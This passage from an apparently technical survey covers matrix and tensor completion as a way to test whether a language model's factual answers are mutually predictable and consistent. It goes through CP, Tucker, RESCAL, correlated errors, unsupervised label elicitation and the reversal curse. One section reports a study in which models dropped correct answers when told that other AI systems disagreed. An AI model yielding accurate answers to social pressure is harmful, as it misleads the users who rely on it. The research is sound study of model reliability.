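The two models therefore predict opposite answers. In this example, the rank-one model fits the visible cells exactly, while the best-fitting model of row and column effects has errors of up to 0.54. Real tables are noisy, so neither model would fit exactly, and the tester has to compare their errors on many hidden cells to choose between them.

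Suppose the tester reveals the missing answer and it is +1.5, which differs from the rank-one prediction by 3.5. If predictions for other hidden cells are typically wrong by about 0.5, this error is seven times the usual size, and the tester flags the answer for checking. The prediction from the model of row and column effects is off by only 0.375, so the tester would not flag the answer using that model. A rank-two model would be useless in a table this small, because it fits the eight visible cells perfectly whatever number goes in the ninth.

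Row and column effects can also look like low-rank structure. A table made only of such effects has a rank of at most two, so a rank-two model may succeed only because some entities and some questions get more yes answers than others. To avoid this, researchers usually subtract the row and column effects first and fit the low-rank model to what remains.

### Predictable answers can still be inconsistent

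In the Sydney example, the language model's "yes" to wording 2 contradicts its "no" to the other two wordings. The model of row and column effects predicts this "yes" almost exactly. If a language model has a regular yes-bias, its contradictions are regular too, and a good completion method will predict them.

In an extreme case, a model says yes equally strongly to each claim and to its negation. Its log-odds might be (2, 2) for the first claim and its negation, (1, 1) for the second pair and (0.5, 0.5) for the third. This table has rank one, so a tester can recover any single hidden cell exactly, even though the model gives a probability of 0.88 to both the first claim and its negation. A coherent model would give (2, −2), (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5), which is also a rank-one table and just as easy to complete. The tables differ in their column numbers, which are (1, 1) for the incoherent model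 and (1, −1) for the coherent one. Prediction error alone cannot distinguish them, so the tester has to compare the signs of the fitted numbers with what logic requires.

Answers can also be consistent without being predictable from one another. A model might answer, for each of a hundred scientists, whether that person was born on an even day of the month. No combination of these answers would be contradictory, and no answer would help predict another.

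For the same reason, a flagged answer may be correct. Most countries that use the euro belong to the European Union, so a low-rank model could predict that Montenegro, which uses the euro, is also a member. A language model's correct answer that Montenegro is not a member could then be flagged. *‘Generalization is hallucination’* (2025) uses the term "artifacts" for new sentences of this kind, which appear when a low-rank completion agrees with all its training text and fills in the gaps. Some artifacts are true, and these count as successful generalisation.

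### CP, Tucker and RESCAL

Laying the question forms side by side loses the information that columns 1 and 31 may ask about the same property in different words. A tensor, a table with three or more dimensions, keeps that information. *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* (Kolda and Bader, 2009) surveys the two standard ways of breaking a tensor into simple parts, CP and Tucker.

The CP decomposition writes each cell as a sum of R products, each with one number for the entity, one for the relation and one for the question form:

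x_ijk = a_i1 b_j1 c_k1 + a_i2 b_j2 c_k2 + … + a_iR b_jR c_kR

The rank of a tensor, as Solomonik defines it in lecture notes, is the smallest R for which this works. With R = 3, the 30,000-cell table needs 3 × (200 + 30 + 5) = 705 numbers. If two wordings of a question have the same c, the number for question form, in every pattern, the model answers them alike. If one wording negates the other, each c should change sign.

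CP ties each entity pattern to one relation pattern and one form pattern. The Tucker decomposition removes this restriction by adding a small core tensor g, whose cells give the strength of each combination:

x_ijk = Σ g_pqs × a_ip × b_jq × c_ks, summed over all p, q and s

With three patterns in each dimension, the core adds 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers to the 705. CP is the special case where g is zero unless p, q and s are equal.

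Both methods can waste information when an entity appears as the subject of some facts and the object of others. Nickel, Tresp and Kriegel (2011), in *A Three-Way Model for Collective Learning on Multi-Relational Data*, introduced RESCAL to deal with this. For each relation r, it uses a square matrix X_r whose rows are subjects and whose columns are objects, and approximates it as:

X_r ≈ A M_r Aᵀ

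Each row of A is a short list of numbers describing one entity, and M_r describes how relation r combines the subject's numbers with the object's. The predicted value for subject i and object j is a_iᵀ M_r a_j. Since M_r need not be symmetric, (France, capital, Paris) and (Paris, capital, France) can get different values. RESCAL is a Tucker model that uses the same numbers for an entity whether it is the subject or the object, and does not compress the relations.

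Nickel and his co-authors tested RESCAL on United States presidents and vice presidents. A 93 by 93 by 3 tensor recorded who served under whom and each person's party. They deleted the party of one tenth of the people at a time and predicted it from the remaining facts. A president and vice president usually belong to the same party. If Al and Lyndon both belong to Party X, their descriptions become similar, which makes the descriptions of their presidents, Bill and John, similar too. John's known party then helps to predict Bill's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, RESCAL scored 0.78, CP 0.44 and random guessing 0.16. CP did badly because it describes a person separately as subject and as object, so what it learns from Al's party doesn't help it predict Bill's.

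*Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018) likewise reports that CP was known to do poorly on databases of facts compared with more specialised methods. Tucker models are still used for this task, and *Knowledge Graph Completion with Mixed Geometry Tensor Factorization* (2025) extends one with a term based on hyperbolic geometry. Lee and colleagues warn that tensors are generally much harder to complete than matrices, because they have no equivalent of the standard decomposition that most matrix methods use.

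To apply RESCAL to a language model, a tester would replace the database's ones and zeros with log-odds and give each combination of relation and question form its own matrix M. The original method sets unknown facts to zero, but a log-odds of zero means a probability of 50%, so the tester must leave hidden cells out of the fit. *The Tensor Memory Hypothesis* (2017), a proposal about human memory, already uses a Tucker tensor to model the log-odds that a fact triple belongs to what someone knows. This model should predict unstored facts that follow from stored ones, for example that a man called Max lives in Bavaria and in Germany. Tensor methods have had mixed results when applied to the internals of language models. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, found little generalisation on ordinary data.

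### Tables of answers and tables of correctness

Researchers often fill in missing entries in tables that record only whether a model's answers were correct, not what the answers were. These tables measure what the model knows rather than what it believes.

For yes/no questions, the content table and the correctness table differ only in the signs of some cells. A model that gives log-odds of 3 to "France is in Europe" and −3 to "Japan is in Europe" has the content row (3, −3) and the correctness row (3, 3). If a model is right about everything with the same confidence, all the cells of its correctness table are equal and the table has rank one, however complicated the facts are. If every statement is true, the two tables are identical, so a content table built only from true statements is also a correctness table.

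A correctness table loses more information when questions are open-ended. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France and one that names Nice both get a zero. A model that answers "Lyon" to one wording and "Nice" to another gets a zero for both, so the table doesn't show that it contradicted itself.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the whole completion procedure to a table of scores for 84 language models (rows) on 133 benchmarks (columns). Only 23.3% of the cells had published values. They converted percentage scores to log-odds, hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them with row effects, column effects and a rank-two remainder. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. In the completed table, the main pattern was general ability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. Such predictions can help people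 avoid running expensive tests. They show which models are strong, but not whether any one model's answers agree with each other. Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction* (2021) had earlier used CP to fill gaps in a four-way table of language-processing scores.

Psychologists have long modelled tables of right and wrong exam answers with item response theory. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies this theory with language models as the exam takers. It starts from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are the language model's ability plus the question's easiness. These two terms have the same form as the row and column effects in the Sydney example. The paper then adds a term based on the distance between a language model and a question in a shared space, because two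 language models with equal ability may be good at different questions.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that, even after allowing for ability, success on one question may help to predict success on another because both depend on some further factor. A stored fact could be such a factor. If a model that gives Curie's birthplace correctly in one question form also does so in the others more often than its general ability and the difficulty of the questions predict, its answers may come from the same source. However, a table that records only whether each answer is correct cannot show whether the model's wrong answers agree. The nominal response model, which *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Bock in 1972, comes closer to showing this because it gives each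 wrong option its own parameters.

### Choosing which cells to hide

What a successful prediction shows depends on what the tester left visible.

| Hidden | Still visible | What good predictions show |
|---|---|---|
| One form of a fact | The same fact in other forms | Rewording changes the answer little, or in a regular way |
| Every form of a fact | Other facts about the entity, and the same relation for other entities | Different facts about an entity predict each other |
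| A whole relation, in every form, for a group of entities | That relation for all other entities | Links between relations carry over to new entities |
| All but a few answers about an entity | Those few answers | A few answers are enough to predict the rest |

Hiding single cells at random is the easiest of these tests, because a predictor can copy the answer from other wordings of the same question. If the tester hides a random 20% of the cells, and one of them is whether Portugal uses the euro in one wording, about three of the four other wordings remain visible on average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had the same problem with near-identical versions of models and benchmarks, and merged them so that the predictor could not just copy one version from another.

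The test on presidents hid party membership for a group of people. If Nickel and his co-authors had hidden every party membership in the data, the method could not have learned how party relates to anything else. The same limit applies to an answer table. The tester can hide "uses the euro" for fifty countries, but if they hide it for all 200, no completion method can predict it without outside information.

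*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) held out a tenth of the models at a time from a table of benchmark scores. For each held-out model, it revealed between one and fifteen scores and predicted the others. A similar test on an answer table would show how many questions about a country a tester has to ask to predict the remaining answers.

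### Noise and the choice of rank

A perfect predictor would still make errors if the answers vary. Suppose a tester estimates a probability from ten sampled replies and seven are "yes". The log-odds are log(7/3), or about 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.7. Ten yeses out of ten would give infinite log-odds, so the tester has to cap extreme values.

Measuring the same cell repeatedly shows how much of the variation is noise. If the log-odds in a table have a variance of 5, and repeated measurements of the same cell have a variance of 1, the best possible predictor explains (5 − 1)/5 = 80% of the variance, a limit called the noise ceiling. A completion that explains 60% has reached three-quarters of that ceiling. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that benchmark scores can change by 1 to 3 points between identical runs and by more than 5 points when the testing software changes. Their median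 error of 4.6 points may therefore be close to the lowest achievable for such mixed data.

A completion whose rank is too low misses real patterns, while one whose rank is too high fits noise and predicts hidden cells worse. The tester should choose the rank using one set of hidden cells and report the error on another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried a range of ranks and found the lowest error at rank two for both raw scores and log-odds.

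A rank is hard to interpret as the number of separate things a model knows, because it depends on the scale of measurement. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that a simple stretching of the scale can turn a low-rank matrix into one of effectively high rank. With −2 in the missing cell, the table about capitals has rank one in log-odds. Converting its cells to probabilities raises the rank to three, although the model's answers have not changed.

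Accurately predicting a table's missing entries is also only weak evidence that a few patterns produced the table. Some of the methods in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison predict a score from the most closely correlated benchmarks or models, without assuming anything about the table's rank. Several of these had a median error of about 4.65 points, compared with 4.63 for the chosen low-rank method, although they made no prediction for 14% to 26% of the hidden cells.

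### Baselines from averages, entities and popularity

The simplest baseline is the average answer to each question. Most countries are outside Europe, so always predicting "no" for "is in Europe" will usually be right. Matrix or tensor completion is informative only to the extent that it predicts answers more accurately than this baseline.

Each entity needs its own baseline, because a model may associate a name with certain answers regardless of the question. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, examined questions about who developed a piece of software and which programming language it uses. They replaced the name SLIB with JDeveloper and measured how the relative probability of "Oracle Corporation" and "Java" changed. They then recorded the change in the model's hidden state for one question and added it to the hidden state for the other,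 to see how much of the effect carried over.

In Llama-3.2-1B, this removed 49% of the error from predicting no change. But most of the transferred change was a shift common to both questions, such as towards "Oracle Corporation" whether the question was about JDeveloper's developer or its language. For the part specific to each relation, the transferred change made predictions about 11% worse. Larger Qwen and Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did better on this part in a later test with new entities. If one answer about JDeveloper predicts another, that is poor evidence of related beliefs until a tester has subtracted such shared associations.

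Popularity has a similar effect. Language models have rich coverage of prominent entities, as Chen, Razniewski and Weikum (2023) note in *Knowledge Base Completion for Long-Tail Entities*. A model's log-odds may be far from zero on most questions about France and close to zero on most questions about Tuvalu. Someone who knew only how often people read each country's Wikipedia page could then predict the model's confidence in each answer, but not whether the answer is "yes" or "no". The tester should therefore report errors in the sign of the log-odds separately from errors in their size.

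An untrained network can also serve as a baseline. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) compares the low-rank structure of trained models' outputs with that of a random model's outputs. This comparison helps distinguish effects of training from artifacts of the measurement.

### The truth confound and matching errors

Even a completion that beats all of these baselines may show only that the language model is accurate. If the model answers nearly all questions correctly, its answer table nearly copies the facts, including their patterns. For example, countries that use the euro are mostly in Europe and mostly in the European Union. A language model that had memorised the facts as 30,000 unrelated sentences would produce the same table. A low-rank model fitted only to Wikidata, without any of the language model's answers, could complete the table just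 as well.

Errors do not get their structure from the world in this way. If a model wrongly believes that Marie Curie was born in Lyon and uses that belief to answer related questions, it should also say that she was born in France. "Germany" would be wrong too, but it would not match the first error. The test is whether a wrong answer to one question predicts the particular wrong answer to another. Two wrong answers are not enough, because obscure facts produce errors in every form of question.

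Suppose a model names the wrong birth city for 300 people, and each city is in a different country from the right one. (A wrong city in the right country, such as Kraków for Marie Curie, would be weak evidence of consistency, since the model could name Poland simply because Poland is correct.) The tester then asks for each person's country of birth in a separate conversation. For 150 people, the model names the country of its own wrong city. For the other 150, its two answers contradict each other, even when it gets the country right.

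Some of the matches behind a 50% match rate would occur even if nothing in the model connected the two guesses. Lyon and France, for example, are both natural guesses for someone who worked in France. To estimate how often such matches occur, the tester can pair the model's wrong cities with the countries that other, similarly accurate models name for the same people. If 30% of these pairs match, the correction used earlier for agreement between answers gives (0.50 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.29. The model's errors then match more often than natural guesses alone would explain, though the corrected figure is well below the raw 50%.

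Studies of agreement between models show why this baseline is necessary. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. They counted agreement only where both models in a pair were wrong, because accurate models agree on many questions by being right. In these cases, the two models chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A single model that makes the same error in two question forms 60% of the time may therefore be no more consistent than two separate models.

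Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built a correction of this kind into their measure. They asked each model every question five times and compared all combinations of replies from two models. Among the combinations in which at least one reply was wrong, they calculated the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. If the models' errors are independent, the expected share is:

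expected share = (p₁ × p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁ × p₂) × h

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is the probability that two wrong replies to the same question match. Tieman and Markou estimate h from all the other models. A tester could use the same formula for two forms of a question given to one model. With error rates of 20% and 30% and h = 0.5, the expected share is 0.06/0.44 × 0.5, or about 7%. If the observed share is 25%, the corrected score is (0.25 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or about 0.19. Like the earlier corrections, the formula assumes that all questions are equally difficult.

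The comparison with other models can also be too strict. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and if that text contains a widespread mistake, several models may learn it and apply it consistently. Subtracting the other models' answers then removes real consistency along with the errors that the questions themselves tend to produce. Errors that only one model makes avoid this problem, but the strongest models make few such errors on well-known facts, so the tester has to look for them among obscure entities, where the answers are also noisiest. Matching errors also don't show whether the model used one stored record or worked out the country from the city each time. Separating the variation due to facts from the variation due to tasks makes this easier to study.

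## How far a model's outputs predict one another

No study cited here applies the full completion test to one model's factual answers across entities, relations and question forms, but each covers part of it. They measure how well a few patterns summarise a model's outputs on ordinary text, what small models put in the blank cells of a table of facts, whether answers about the same entity tend to be right or wrong together, and how well a model can predict one label from many others.

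### The rank of outputs on ordinary text

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty arrange a model's predictions in what they call an extended logit matrix. Each row is a history, which is the beginning of a piece of text. Each column combines a future, which is some text placed after the history, with one token that might come next. (A token is a word or part of a word.) For history h, future f and token z, the cell is:

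L(h, f, z) = log P(z | h, f) − average over all tokens z′ of log P(z′ | h, f)

For example, h could be "Malta is an island. Its", f could be "capital is" and z could be "Valletta". The cell shows how strongly the model predicts "Valletta" at that point, compared with the average token. A row shows how one history affects the model's predictions after every future in the matrix. If the matrix has low rank, a short list of numbers for each history is enough to work out its entire row.

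When the matrix includes no futures, its rank must be fairly low, because a model computes its next-token probabilities from a single list of a few thousand numbers. Golowich and colleagues show that this constraint puts no useful limit on the rank once the matrix includes longer futures, so a low rank there reflects what the model has learned.

The researchers took 200-character passages, mainly from Wikipedia, and cut each one at a random point at least 50 characters in. From half of the passages they kept the text before the cut, called a history, and from the other half the text after it, called a future. Every cell in the matrix therefore joins text from two different passages, so the start of an article about an airfield might be followed by the end of a sentence about a singer. They repeated the study with scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and general web pages. The largest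 matrices had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures. To save memory, the researchers kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future, which still left about 5 billion cells.

The probabilities implied by a low-rank approximation came closer to the model's real ones as the rank rose from 5 to 500. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more, fell along a power law. It fell in much the same way in matrices with a half to a sixteenth as many cells.

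A second measure was the size of each successive pattern in the matrix, known as its singular value. The i-th largest was roughly C × i^(−α), where C is a constant and α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Four smaller trained models gave broadly similar results. The squared error left after r patterns is the sum of i^(−2α) over the rest, up to a constant factor. When α is above 0.5, this sum stays finite however large the matrix is, so a fixed number of patterns can achieve any given relative accuracy. Below 0.5, the number of patterns needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size.

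However, 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law held exactly, 500 patterns would leave about 25% of the squared variation unexplained in a matrix with 10,000 rows, and about 60% in a matrix of unlimited size. Both figures exclude the largest pattern, as the fit does. Reducing the 60% to 25% would take more than 100 million patterns. Golowich and colleagues also note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as matrices grow. The outputs are much easier to compress than a random matrix of the same size, but a handful of patterns does not generate them.

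Training produces most of this structure. In OLMo-1b before any training, α was about 0.374, and the divergence from a low-rank approximation did not follow a consistent power law as the matrix grew. The divergence dropped sharply early in training, then rose slowly towards its final value. Golowich and colleagues leave the cause open, but one possible explanation is that a model first learns grammar and topics, which a few patterns can summarise, and later learns individual facts, which they can't.

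The most similar rows suggest that many of the patterns concern topic. For example, the history closest to one about Shiroro Airfield in Nigeria was about a Canadian air base in New Brunswick, which shares its subject but no particular fact. Pairs of different trained models also shared much of this structure, so a good part of it probably comes from the language they learned from rather than from beliefs peculiar to one model. Some of a model's outputs can also be approximately reconstructed from its outputs on other text.

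An approximation can fit general text well on average and still get rare facts wrong. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million combinations of history and future depend on a specific fact, and that the approximation gets all of these badly wrong, with a divergence of 5 each. The average divergence would rise by only 0.0005. The approximation was also fitted to a matrix with no cells hidden, so its accuracy shows that the outputs are compressible, but not that some of them predict the others. A completion test could use the study's method for measuring the rank of one model's outputs, but the tester would have to replace the Wikipedia passages with questions about facts.

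### Confident answers in the gaps

The Montenegro example showed that completion can fill a gap with a falsehood. Wong (2025) argues in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions* that language models fill gaps this way during training. Wong treats a training set of three-word sentences as a tensor with a cell for every possible sentence. From "mouse eats cheese", a model learns that "cheese" follows "mouse eats" and that other words don't. It learns nothing directly about word pairs that never occur in the training set, such as "mouse eat", so those parts of the tensor are blank.

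Wong trained very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 400 sets of random word triples. Each transformer had a single layer. Wong then counted the triples that were absent from the training set but whose third word the model predicted with a probability of at least 0.95. There were 5 to 20 times as many of these confident new triples as training triples.

A small table illustrates the connection with rank. Suppose a model learns that Jack and Jill are siblings and that Jane and John are siblings, but nothing about the other two pairs in the table.

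| | Jill | John |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | siblings | ? |
| Jane | ? | siblings |

The table has rank one if both gaps are filled with "siblings", because the two rows are then identical, and rank two if both are filled with "not siblings". A method that favours low rank will therefore fill both gaps with "siblings", although Jack could be John's father. In Wong's parallel example, the same step uses "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese" to predict "cheese" after the ungrammatical "mouse eat", a completion that a user would probably welcome. The two tables have the same form, so only outside information can show which completions are acceptable. Wong concludes that generalisation and fabrication are the same mechanism, distinguished by its results.

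The four sibling claims could all be true together. If a model made up two of them, it would contradict neither its training data nor itself, and a completion method would predict both perfectly. A model's answers can therefore be highly predictable and free of contradictions even when many of them are false.

The counts are weak evidence about large models, because random triples contain nothing to generalise from and the toy models had to predict some word after every pair, whereas a chatbot can say that it doesn't know. Real training text also contains facts that rule out many false completions, such as that John is Jack's son. In a second experiment, Wong trained 165 models of different sizes on the same 29 triples. Smaller models produced more confident new triples, as expected from the argument about rank, but even the larger ones produced more than ten times as many as they had learned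 from, so low rank is not the whole explanation. Wong acknowledges that the trends may not persist in full-sized models, where testing every possible sentence is infeasible.

Wong suggests training a model to output an "unsupported" token after some of the combinations that are missing from its training text. This could reduce fabrication, but by the same argument it might also remove useful generalisations. A completion test could use Wong's table of triples and count of the cells that a model fills in, though the triples are meaningless and each appears in only one form.

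### Answers about the same entity

By 2024 there was evidence that popularity does not fully explain why a model knows more about some entities than others. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, introduced KEEN, a method that estimates how much a model knows about an entity from the entity's name alone. They gave a model the words "This document describes" followed by a name such as "Napoleon", and recorded its internal activations at the end of the name. They then trained a probe on these activations to predict what share of questions about the entity the model would answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each.

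For models from GPT-2 XL to LLaMA2 13B, the predictions of KEEN's main versions had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' real accuracy, compared with at most 0.32 for the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. This comparison may understate how well page views predict accuracy, because a few pages have vastly more views than the rest, which distorts a correlation. In a separate test on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, the logarithm of page views reached 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66, though KEEN did better in all the other comparisons. KEEN estimates accuracy for a whole row of the answer table at once but, like a correctness table, cannot show whether the wrong answers agree.

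Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, ask whether a model's answers to related questions predict how likely it is to keep a correct answer under pressure. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they told the model that several other AI systems had all given the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

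Thirty identical answers are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will keep its answer when challenged. Changing the answer doesn't prove that the model lacked a belief, though. A person who is fairly sure of a date may also change their answer when everyone else in the room names a different one, and this can be sensible if the others are usually reliable.

To find out which answers are likely to survive, Xu and colleagues define a score called neighbour-consistency belief, or NCB:

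NCB = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is the share of samples in which the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding shares for m related questions. The second factor is a geometric mean, so a single low share can reduce it sharply. Suppose the model always answers the main question correctly, and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 20% of the time. The NCB is (1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2)^(1/4), or about 0.62, whereas the ordinary average of the four shares is 0.725. If any of the related shares is zero, the NCB is zero.

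The dataset has 2,000 facts that do not change over time, with about eight related questions each. Another language model wrote the related questions, and three human experts checked them. One main question is which city in Waldo County, Maine, the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in. A model answered Belfast every time, but when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. When given a passage stating that Burnham Junction is in Waldo County, it changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

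For the main comparison, the researchers took the questions that each model answered correctly in every sample and ranked them by NCB. They then exposed the model to two kinds of interference, text from supposed peers and text from sources such as a blog or a scientific journal. Some of this text asserted a falsehood, while some only stated true facts about the wrong entity, such as Leibniz when the right answer was Newton. The table shows the percentage fall in accuracy for the 35% of questions with the highest NCB and the 35% with the lowest.

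| Model | Peers, high NCB | Peers, low NCB | Sources, high NCB | Sources, low NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

In every case, accuracy fell by about 8 to 11 points more in the low group, although standard confidence measures would treat both groups as equally well known. The gap did not shrink steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to reconsider its answer usually reduced the drop in accuracy, while step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it. For Qwen2.5-32B's low group, reasoning increased the drop under peer pressure from 25.7% to 31.6%.

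Popularity could explain much of the difference. A language model rated each fact's popularity from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 in the high-NCB group and about 4 in the low-NCB group. The high-NCB group's questions were also easier. Text about a popular entity repeats the main fact and the related ones many times, so a model could memorise each of them separately. Comparing facts of equal popularity and difficulty would help settle this.

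NCB also measures whether the related answers are correct, not whether they are consistent, a limitation it shares with many of the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues compare only cases in which the main answer is right, so some wrong related answers contradict it, as in the Waldo County example, but others don't. If the model had wrongly denied that Belfast is on the coast of Maine, its NCB would have fallen just as much, even though Belfast could still be where the railroad began.

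The score requires few questions, which may be the most useful result for a completion test. When the researchers kept only a fifth of the related questions, about two per fact, high-NCB answers still held up better than low-NCB ones. A few answers about an entity may therefore help predict the rest, although this could again be an effect of popularity.

They also tried to make new knowledge more resistant to interference. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it did not know, teaching it to give the same answer whether the question came alone, after a passage about related facts or after unrelated web text. Its accuracy under interference was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods, but it was trained on 30,000 examples, three times as many as the others used. The training also included both related and unrelated passages, so the result does not show that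 learning the related facts caused the improvement.

### Predicting each label from all the others

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the language model itself to predict each answer from the rest. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), labels a set of statements as true or false without any human labels. It looks for labels that predict one another well, which it measures with a score for mutual predictability:

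mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other statements and their labels)

Here xᵢ is a statement and yᵢ is its label. To compute one term, the researchers filled the model's prompt with as many of the other labelled statements as would fit, then read off the probability the model gave yᵢ. This amounts to hiding one cell at a time and predicting it with a language model instead of a low-rank formula. The best possible score is zero, which occurs when the model gives every label a probability of 1. If it gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the total score is 100 × log 0.9, or −10.5. With a probability of 0.6 for each, the total is −51.1.

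ICM multiplies this score by a constant and subtracts the number of contradictory pairs of labels. Simple rules define a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be true. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. The search always keeps a change that improves the total and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, though less often as it goes on, which helps it escape poor early choices.

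The researchers trained Llama models on the labels that ICM produced and tested them on new examples. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. On judging solutions to school maths problems, accuracy was 77.0% with ICM's labels and 78.1% with the correct ones. On choosing the better of two chatbot replies, it was 68.0% with ICM's labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators. Without examples in the prompt, the same models often did no better than guessing on these tasks.

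These results are striking for a method that uses no correct labels, and Wen and colleagues report that they suspected a mistake at first. One of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that such methods are unsupervised only in a narrow sense, because the whole process includes the model's original training on text. The methods can produce accurate labels because that text was accurate.

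Wen and colleagues randomly changed some correct labels until the set was as accurate as ICM's. Models given ICM's labels as examples did substantially better than models given the randomly changed ones. ICM's errors therefore differ from random errors, and the researchers suspect that they fit the model's own understanding of the task. This would be expected if wrong beliefs came in related groups. But the errors might also have fallen mostly on ambiguous statements, where a wrong label does less harm as an example.

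### When predictable labels are wrong

The simplest way for labels to predict each other is to all be the same. If every statement is labeled "true", the model will soon predict "true" with great confidence. Without its contradiction rule, ICM almost always gave every example the same label when comparing chatbot replies, though this rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

Mutual predictability can also fail to distinguish a set of labels from its opposite. Suppose a model treats "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw is Marie Curie's birthplace" as equivalent, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to both being true and 0.2 to both being false. Given either label, it assigns a probability of 1 to the same label for the other statement. Labelling both statements true therefore gets the maximum score of zero, and so does labelling both false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* defines coherence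 as the joint likelihood of a model's outputs, which would be 0.8 for the first labelling and 0.2 for the second. Joint likelihood favours the correct labels here, but it would favour the wrong ones if the model assigned them a higher probability.

In practice, other statements help break such ties. Even when ICM started with entirely wrong labels on TruthfulQA, its final accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected the early labels.

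A harder problem arises when the labels follow some property other than truth. Suppose common opinion is right about 70 of 100 statements, so labels that follow it are 70% accurate. If the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the others, the labels score −10.5, the same as equally predictable labels that are all correct. They may also contain no contradictions. ICM's 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA shows that it mostly avoided this problem there, but the researchers could check that only because they already had the correct answers.

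ICM depends on the intended property being salient to the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since mentioning the sun has no bearing on how the model judges poems. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that people cannot detect but that are more salient to a model than truth. It tests methods of this kind on maths problems with such features added to the prompts.

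ICM also chooses its labels to make them predictable, so a high score doesn't show whether the model's original answers were consistent. A tester could instead ask each question in a separate conversation and use the model's answers as the labels, including the wrong ones. The tester would then compare their mutual predictability with that of a set that has the same number of errors placed at random, on questions of similar difficulty, and the same balance of "true" and "false". A higher score for the model's answers would be evidence that its errors follow a pattern, but that pattern could still be a popular misconception or a habit of answering. To link the errors to particular facts, the tester would still have to look for matching errors, as in the example of wrong birth cities and countries.

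## How models represent relations, and why reversed questions fail

A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother may be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although both questions concern the same fact. Researchers named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. A model that could look the fact up from either name would tend to answer both questions correctly or neither. Later studies have worked out when the reversal curse occurs, and other studies have examined how models internally represent relations such as "mother" or "capital".

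### The original experiment

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities so that no model could have read about them before. One was Daphne Barrington, the director of a fictitious work called *A Journey Through Time*. In the training text, 30 of the facts always appeared with the name before the description, and another 30 always appeared with the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The researchers trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on this text and then asked it new questions in both directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

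| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

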